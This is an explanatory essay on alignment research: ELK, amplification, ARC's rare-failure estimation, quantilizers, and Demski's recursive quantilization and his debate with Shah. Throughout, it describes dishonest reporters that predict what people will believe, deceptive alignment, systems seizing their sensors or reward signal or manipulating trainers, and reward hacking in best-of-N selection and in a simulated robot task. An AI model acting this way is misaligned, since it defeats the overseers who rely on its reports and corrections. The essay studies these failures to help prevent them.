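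Amplification helps by increasing the number of cases in which the overseer knows the truth, but it can't supply labels for facts that even the amplified overseer misses. Christiano had noted that the amount of computation might distinguish honest reporters from dishonest ones, because a dishonest reporter has to compute what happened and then what people will believe, whereas an honest one can stop after the first step. Training could therefore favour reporters that do less computation, but favouring less computation everywhere may also make the system less capable.

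According to a comment on *notes on learning the prior*, one way to make learning the prior safe is to get something like ELK to work, then let the model act only on the knowledge that people can interpret. Learning the prior would then depend on solving ELK, the problem that replaced it on Christiano's agenda.

In December 2022, Christiano explained his focus to Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He described a model with one output that proposes plans and another that judges them, both using the same internal machinery and data. He was working on cases where the planning output reflects an implicit understanding of what a plan will do, but the judging output doesn't use that understanding to answer questions.

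ARC has since turned to a more mathematical problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one ARC researcher's personal view of a plan to estimate from a model's weights how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The aim is to detect behaviour so rare that it might never appear in tests. ARC's matching sampling principle proposes that, for any type of network, some method can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones.

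ARC has found such a method for a simple type of network. It calculates how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer, and is more efficient than sampling when averaged over random weights. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random. ARC hopes to record their structure as training creates it, since most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a finished program so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.

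This is far from a usable safety method. The researcher says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it in an estimate. Another line of work, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, as the video of the vault would. It is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

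### What Christiano still expects from amplification

Christiano still saw a use for amplification after his own research moved on. In a 2023 exchange with Wei Dai, he wrote that neither amplification nor debate was likely to keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress, largely because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign that such arguments were yet a practical problem for aligning systems modestly better than people. He also thought that splitting up tasks had become a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the major labs. His main regret was trying it too early, with GPT-3.

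He preferred to have overseers judge an AI system's proposed actions before it carries them out, which is how he had always meant to use amplification. Rewarding good results instead makes use of knowledge the overseers lack, but it can also reward the system for seizing control of the sensors that measure those results. In 2023, he thought judging actions in advance was competitive in most areas, but could quickly fall further behind rewarding results as AI improved. He also regarded a large gap as a warning sign of deceptive alignment, because it would mean that the model understands things about the world that its overseers don't.

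## Recursive quantilization: limiting search at every meta-level

Christiano tried to make search safer by giving it better judges. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different approach, the quantilizer, which limits how hard a search can optimize for a flawed judge's score. Abram Demski later tried to build a whole reasoning system from quantilizers, which would limit every search, including the searches for better ways to search.

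### Picking at random from the top one per cent

A quantilizer needs a value function, which scores options, and a safe distribution, which generates options that are rarely catastrophic. It ranks the options by score, discards all but the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left. With q = 1 it samples from the safe distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like an ordinary search for the highest score.

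MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the safe distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. People trying to make money on the stock market very rarely do anything that would crash it, so a quantilizer that uses their actions as its safe distribution will rarely do so either, even if its value function ignores crashes.

The size of "rarely" follows from a short argument. Let S(a) be the probability that the safe distribution generates option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The options that survive had a total probability of q, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. Therefore, for every option,

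Q(a) ≤ S(a) / q

Now add up both sides over all the catastrophic options. If the safe distribution generates one of them with probability c, then

chance of catastrophe ≤ c / q

The quantilizer reaches this limit when every catastrophic option ranks in the top fraction. With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 1%, the limit is 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

One answer in a million could trick the earlier judge. With that judge, this quantilizer would return a trick only once in 10,000 attempts, whereas a search through ten million answers would almost always return one. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the trick looks like and the value function is terrible, because it already assumes that the catastrophic options get the best scores.

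Unfortunately, the same inequality also limits how often the quantilizer picks brilliant options. If the safe distribution produces a revolutionary transit design once in a million attempts, the quantilizer will pick it at most once in 10,000. It can reliably match the best of a person's hundred attempts, as measured by the value function, but it can't reliably find something that people would almost never think of.

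*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Demski co-wrote, compares the method to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the questions of where to get a trusted distribution and how to estimate its risk. Using testing alone, being 95% confident that c is below one in a million would require checking about three million random options and finding no catastrophe among them. Lowering q tends to improve results while the risk rises unseen, so the first sign of trouble may be a sudden failure.

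### When the guarantee runs out

MIRI warned that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Part of the reason is that the added risk multiplies across choices. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, each of which a person would independently take once in 1,000 attempts. The person would take both once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 1% may take each one a tenth of the time and both a hundredth of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the person. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but it requires a safe distribution of whole plans.

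The bound also depends on what the value function leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the part that the score captures and a hidden part. If the hidden part is always harmful, and people's actions cause an average harm of k, a quantilizer's actions cause an average harm of at most k/q. But if people's actions also have hidden benefits that roughly cancel the hidden harms, a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. If both the harms and the benefits are unbounded, only copying people exactly gives a guarantee.

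Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one of them, Hopper, a robot was supposed to travel forwards, but the score rewarded it for leaning forwards. A model trained to maximise this score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts. On all three tasks, they did better than full optimisation by the true measure.

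Quantilizers did less well against simple imitation of all the recordings. A quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of examples may partly explain the weaker results. The top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings contains 38 attempts, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings contains about four.

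Language model developers face a similar choice when they generate N answers and keep the one a scoring model rates highest. The chance that at least one of N samples is catastrophic is at most N × c, so keeping the best of 100 has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It also gives an algorithm for finding a good selection strength.

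*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer selection rule on models that turn images and instructions into actions. A scoring model rated 75 candidates, and the rule favored high-scoring candidates without always taking the top one. In one condition, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely without any selection, 48.7% when it always took the top candidate, and 53.0% with the softer rule. With noisy outputs, the softer rule raised the share only from 44.5% to 45.8% compared with always taking the top candidate. This rule isn't a quantilizer, but the result supports the same basic idea. However, how strongly the rule had to favor high scores to work varied a lot between conditions, and experimenters could find the right strength only because they could measure which tasks had really gone well.

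### A search for a safe way to search

Human behaviour might be an adequate safe distribution for routine decisions, but it is much less useful for choosing a way of reasoning that is better than people's own. Someone would have to search for a distribution that suits this purpose, and that search could also go wrong by returning one that looks safe but isn't.

In 2018, Demski suggested applying the same remedy again. If the search for a safe distribution is dangerous, quantilize that search too. This requires a safe distribution of distributions, and finding that requires another search. For the transit question, the first few levels would be:

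- At the object level, the system chooses a transit design.
- At the first meta-level, it chooses a distribution of designs that the value function scores accurately.
- At the second meta-level, it chooses a distribution of such distributions, containing only ones that the first meta-level can judge accurately.

The value function leads to the same regress, which Demski describes in *Learning Normativity* (2020). Any values designers write down will have loopholes, so they let the system learn values from people. Then they have to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there could lead it to manipulate people or seize control of its own reward signal. So they let it learn how to learn, but then they have to specify how it should do that. Each step seems to gain something, but leaves designers with something else to specify correctly.

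Nobody could train a separate learner for every level, so Demski wanted a single learner to handle all of them and apply lessons from one level to the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level, and so is knowing what a hidden optimiser looks like. The system would start out so unsure of what was safe that it barely optimised anything and mostly asked people questions.

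Demski thought at the time that the idea was fairly hopeless but wanted to see where it led. His main worry was that people would struggle to give useful feedback even a few levels up. Evaluating one transit design is already hard. To judge a distribution of designs, a person would have to look at typical and unusual members, decide whether these were representative, and check that the code generating the distribution wasn't optimizing for some other goal.

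### Learning from feedback that nobody fully trusts

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense people intend when they say "should". His main example is language. Children learn to speak well from people who make mistakes and from grammar rules that have exceptions. No text, rule or teacher defines correct usage perfectly. A good reader can still recognise a typo, but a model that only imitates text learns to produce typos as often as they occur in that text.

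From this he derives criteria for a learning system. One is that it must allow for any piece of feedback being wrong. If a trainer's ratings are worse just before lunch, the system should be able to learn this and give those ratings less weight. It should also work out what people mean, since someone who calls an answer "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad. Feedback about how to interpret feedback can also be wrong, so designers cannot write down one measure at any level and safely optimise it as far as possible.

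Other criteria concern how the system reaches its answers. Labelling answers as good or bad can't rule out manipulation, because a manipulated person will label the answers as good. People therefore need to be able to criticise the reasoning in every part of the system. If one component produces answers and a second applies people's corrections to it, people must be able to correct the second component too. Otherwise a bad aim could remain there.

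The system also has to generalise from these corrections. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to an honest hypothesis and 10% each to two similar malign ones. If a person deletes one of the malign hypotheses, ordinary probability theory rescales the rest, and the other malign hypothesis rises from 10% to about 11%. Without generalisation, people would have to find every malign hypothesis themselves. Demski wants the system to treat the remaining malign hypothesis as suspicious because it resembles the deleted one.

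A 2021 review by Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman called Demski's essay a thought-provoking account of a difficult class of problems. They doubted the language example, because journalists and novelists follow different standards and there may be no single ideal of correct usage to learn. They also pointed out that the essay doesn't show that its criteria are necessary for safety, although Demski addressed this in a later essay. None of the suggested ways to end the regress satisfied them, but they accepted that a research agenda only has to describe the open problems.

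Demski's first formal model failed two of his own criteria. It consisted of objects that each contained an answer, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for how hard to optimise. A quantilizer would take the value function from one object, the safe distribution from another and the setting from a third, and use them to pick a new object. Repeating this might eventually lead to a stationary distribution, which another round of quantilizing would leave unchanged. People could give feedback at any level by making certain objects less likely.

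However, the rules for turning feedback into such changes were fixed in advance, so the system could never learn to interpret feedback better. A malign starting object could also select successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs, and then disappear. By the time people examined the stationary distribution, the original object would no longer be there to correct. They could still delete it from the starting distribution, but the system wouldn't learn anything general from this.

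### Systems that choose their successors

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, from December 2020, tries to fix both problems. Its basic object is a question-answering system, which might be a program or a neural network. People can ask the system how to improve a city's transport, for example, but they can also ask it for a way to score other question-answering systems or for a safe distribution of them.

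In the ideal version, which has unlimited computing power, the process runs as follows:

1. People supply a first safe distribution of question-answering systems and a first value function for judging them.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution of systems.
3. The process draws two systems independently from the new distribution. One supplies a value function and the other a safe distribution.
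4. A quantilizer uses these to produce the next distribution, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until another round changes nothing.

The dependencies form a tree, since every system after the first stage depends on two systems from the stage before. A system from the tenth stage depends on 2⁹ = 512 systems from the first. Each system's judge comes from a separate branch, so it may notice mistakes that the system would miss in its own work.

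People's feedback goes into one large collection. Much of it is questions with human answers, as in iterated amplification, which give the first systems their general knowledge. In other examples, people inspect a system's code or network and mark it as acceptable or bad, or mark particular steps in its reasoning as bad. The systems learn to inspect one another in the same way. People can therefore correct the starting distribution and have their corrections generalise, which was impossible in the earlier model.

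The first value function uses the literal meaning of all this feedback. If a trainer calls a transit assessment "weird" and gives it a low score, systems that produce similar assessments score lower in the first round. A later system may infer that the trainer meant "unusual" and evaluate its successors on that basis. Demski hoped to combine two conflicting aims. People's literal feedback always shapes the start of the process, so no system can ignore people entirely, but later systems can reinterpret any of that feedback.

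Nobody could run the ideal tree, so Demski proposed an approximation modelled on iterated amplification. Let Aₙ be the distribution that the nth round of quantilizing produces, and let Dₙ be a faster model that has learned to generate systems from it. Then:

A₁ = the result of quantilizing with the human-supplied value function and safe distribution

Dₙ ≈ Aₙ

Aₙ₊₁ = the result of quantilizing with a value function from one sample of Dₙ and a safe distribution from another

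The second line is the distillation step and the third is amplification. If every copy were perfect, the loop would converge to the same equilibrium as the ideal tree.

This description assumes that people give all their feedback before the process starts. In practice they would want to respond to early results. But a system that has gone through several rounds with little feedback may produce nonsense, or become capable and malign. It may also be so sure that people are mistaken about something important that it ignores their feedback. Demski imagined restarting from scratch after each early batch of feedback, and amplifying further only once the system had learned enough. He admitted that it's hard to tell when it has.

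### How it differs from HCH

Both proposals define an ideal that nobody can run and a training loop that approximates it. Both also let designers postpone big philosophical questions, such as which theory of decision-making is correct, by setting up a process that can work on them. The proposals differ mainly in how that process reasons.

| | HCH and iterated amplification | Recursive quantilization |
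|---|---|---|
| The ideal | A tree of copies of one person | A tree of systems that help choose other systems |
| Amplification | A person answers a question with the model's help | A quantilizer picks new systems, using advice from current ones |
| Distillation | Produces a model that answers questions | Produces a model that generates question-answering systems |
| Who decides how to reason | The person at each node | The current systems, starting from human examples and feedback |
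| Use of search | Only if a person starts one | In every round, limited by q |

Keeping a person at every node probably helps with safety, but it limits the system to splitting up problems in ways that the person thinks of. Demski wanted to allow any real improvement to the reasoning process. If people concluded on reflection that HCH is the ideal way to reason, recursive quantilization should end up approximating HCH, and he would count it as a failure if it couldn't.

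Some people asked Demski whether his proposal could just be advice to Hugh, the human in HCH, since Hugh could read a description of quantilizers and follow it. Demski didn't think it quite could, because a safe HCH can't search freely or use concepts that no human has. In his proposal, the systems learn directly from vast amounts of data, as ordinary neural networks do. People who notice a systematic flaw in a system's reasoning can also add this to the feedback, whereas he saw no systematic way for them to correct HCH.

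A commenter on *Learning Normativity* thought HCH could do this too, given a deep enough tree and enough time for each person. Hugh could ask how to weigh evidence, and how to decide how to weigh evidence, and use the answers. On this view, a separate method would only make the process more efficient. Demski agreed that a system trained by amplification learns to answer questions at every level. But Hugh has to think to ask them, and if he always asks about the level above, he never reaches an answer.

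The advice theory therefore seems to correctly describe what an ideal HCH could do but not what it would do, because Hugh can revise his methods but doesn't have to. Recursive quantilization revises its methods in every round, which also makes its outcome harder to predict.

Demski accepted that his systems may also have to reject some useful ways of reasoning because nobody can verify that they are safe. He argued that this would not be a fault of the method, because no robustly aligned method can use something that human standards of good reasoning can't approve even after many rounds of improvement. This is an appealing ideal, but it assumes that human standards survive all those rounds.

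### Risk that grows with every round

Demski had doubts about this himself, and *Recursive Quantilizers II* ends by listing reasons why quantilizers may be the wrong starting point.

The most obvious is that the bound covers only one round. Suppose each round's output has the highest risk that the bound allows, and the next round inherits that risk in its safe distribution. With q = 1%, the example's figures become:

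| Round | Risk in the safe distribution | Bound on the risk after quantilizing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻² | 1 |

A bound of 1 places no limit on the probability of catastrophe, though it doesn't mean that catastrophe is certain. Choosing less aggressively delays reaching this bound but doesn't prevent it. With q = 50%, the bound doubles each round, so after 20 rounds it has grown about a millionfold and passes 1. A commenter compared this to evolution, in which a single generation can't change much but many generations can produce almost any change.

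The total risk might stay small if each round made the systems better at recognising catastrophes. If the risk were 10⁻⁴ in the first round and halved every round after that, the total over any number of rounds would stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴. But this requires large improvements. For the second round's risk to be 5 × 10⁻⁵ with q = 1%, its safe distribution can have a risk of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 200 times lower than the first round's risk. Demski wanted an argument that such improvements happen, but couldn't see how to make one.

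A second problem is that random choices have more serious consequences here than in an ordinary quantilizer. A mediocre stock-market trade loses a little money, whereas a mediocre value function picks worse systems, which then propose worse value functions and distributions, and nothing in the process necessarily corrects this. Christiano's argument for a broad basin of attraction might apply, but only if each round improves on the last. The first safe distribution would have to land in the basin with very high probability, so designing it may be about as hard as the original problem.

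The third problem concerns how rare good systems are. Suppose one system in a billion is both capable and faithful to the human feedback. To find one, q has to be about 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one in a million is just as coherent but has different values, which would be disastrous. Then

c / q = 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁹ = 1,000

and the bound is useless from the first round. Demski thought something like this was likely, because there should be many value systems that are as internally consistent as ours.

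He also worried more generally that nothing ensures the system's successive versions are consistent with each other, since each round rebuilds the standard for good reasoning from the previous round's principles. Someone might be able to offer the system a series of bets, each acceptable to the version that takes it, that together guarantee a loss. He was also concerned that a quantilizer returns only one system, when combining several partial experts might be better.

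In a comment, Demski suggested starting with a reasonably good system and sampling only small changes to it. Catastrophic changes then need to be rare among small changes, but catastrophic systems no longer have to be rarer than good ones. It isn't obvious, though, which changes count as small. A system might answer almost every question as before, yet recommend a value function that will later recommend its own opposite. Checking for this means comparing the systems that each version would choose, and the systems those systems would choose, which makes sampling much harder.

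He also suggested that each new system should beat the current one in several ways, perhaps by halving the estimated risk of catastrophe, and that the process should stop if it can't find such a system. This seems sensible, because it at least lets the process stop before the risk accumulates. But the estimates come from earlier systems in the chain, so one bad estimate could lead to catastrophe.

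Another difficulty is that quantilizers have no particular reason to build more quantilizers, as *Embedded Agency* points out. MIRI had been more hopeful, because a good safe distribution would make a quantilizer unlikely to do something as bizarre as handing decisions to an all-out optimiser. In the recursive version, however, the systems themselves propose the safe distributions, so what counts as bizarre can change from round to round.

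### Does anyone need feedback at every level?

In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah questioned the aim, doubting that people could give good feedback at high meta-levels. Demski replied that the system only has to be able to use such feedback and doesn't depend on getting it. Shah then asked what the ability was for, and whether Demski would be happy with a version that stopped at level five if people turned out to be unable to give feedback at level six or above.

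Demski answered that it would depend on the circumstances, and that he would change his mind in some of them. But his intuition was that a system needs to reason at all levels to get the concepts people care about right. He compared his aim to Bayes' rule, which would be less useful if it covered only the kinds of evidence people had already met. He thought that if people fail at level six because they can't keep that many levels in mind, the system should try to work out what they would say with a better memory.

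Shah couldn't see how feedback at one level would reach the others. Demski answered that a question-answering system has to be compact, so the same parts of it deal with many levels. If people correct a third-level judgement, systems that would make the same mistake become less likely, and whatever caused the mistake has probably caused mistakes at other levels too. The correction is also an example of how to judge third-level judgements, which is a fourth-level skill. The fifth level should then approve of fourth levels that have this skill, and so on upwards.

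This is plausible for general lessons, such as "don't trust an answer that you got by manipulating someone". It is less convincing where a new level raises a new kind of problem, because nothing people have said would apply to it.

They also disagreed about the order of feedback. Shah argued that if early feedback affects how the system reads later feedback, a bad start could lock in a policy of ignoring people, but that if the order makes no difference, the system can't be getting better at interpretation over time. Demski thought restarting avoids this dilemma, because each time the literal first stage reads all the feedback ever given, and later stages reread it with their improved understanding. Shah still thought the first stage could lock in a bad interpretation. He suspected a misunderstanding and said he would write the proposal as pseudocode to find it, but neither of them thought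 this worth the effort.

Demski's reply deals with the order in which feedback arrives, but not with a bad literal reading in the first stage, which every restart would repeat. They couldn't settle this basic question in a long exchange, which suggests that the proposal was still too vague to test.

This reflected a disagreement about how much a safety method has to guarantee. Shah didn't think a method needs to work at every level of capability. He thought it would be enough to notice when it stops working and be able to fix it. For example, a system could act freely in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe default everywhere else, and people could extend the list over time. He thought suitable techniques might stay reliable while computing power grew by many orders of magnitude.

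Demski worried that people would misjudge how capable a system is. GPT-3 could imitate many writers, so it must have been capable of more than any one imitation revealed. Safeguards designed for a system five times as intelligent as a person may fail if the system is smarter than that. He also objected to Shah's remark that a system with a decent notion of being helpful is "probably fine", because an argument with many such steps isn't reliable. Shah agreed that the phrase wasn't enough evidence.

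Shah's approach depends on catching failures in time, whereas Demski's depends on starting with a good enough system. Demski conceded that this initial system might have to be so competent that its designers would already need to know how to align a superhuman AI, which would make the rounds unnecessary. Yudkowsky had made the same criticism of iterated amplification. But if Shah is right that people can align somewhat stronger systems step by step, one of those systems might eventually be good enough to start Demski's process.

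### Work since 2020

There has been little direct follow-up. *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, posted in February 2024, compares several frameworks for systems that never treat any set of human values as final. It rates recursive quantilization as the most promising because the process has a definite notion of improvement and can always continue for another round if values change. It also says the idea is so abstract that it is unclear how to implement it in code. The author was still planning a small experiment to compare the frameworks, so the rating reflects argument and intuition rather than experimental results.

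Demski has continued to require that every part of a system be open to feedback, but has explored this idea without quantilizers. In one later version, hypotheses are traders that bet against one another on what is true, and a trainer can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels out another's bets. This lets people directly oppose any hypothesis, even one that predicts the evidence perfectly while planning to manipulate them. Demski argues that a safe system needs something like this, but does not claim that it is enough, because people still have to recognise which traders are manipulating them.
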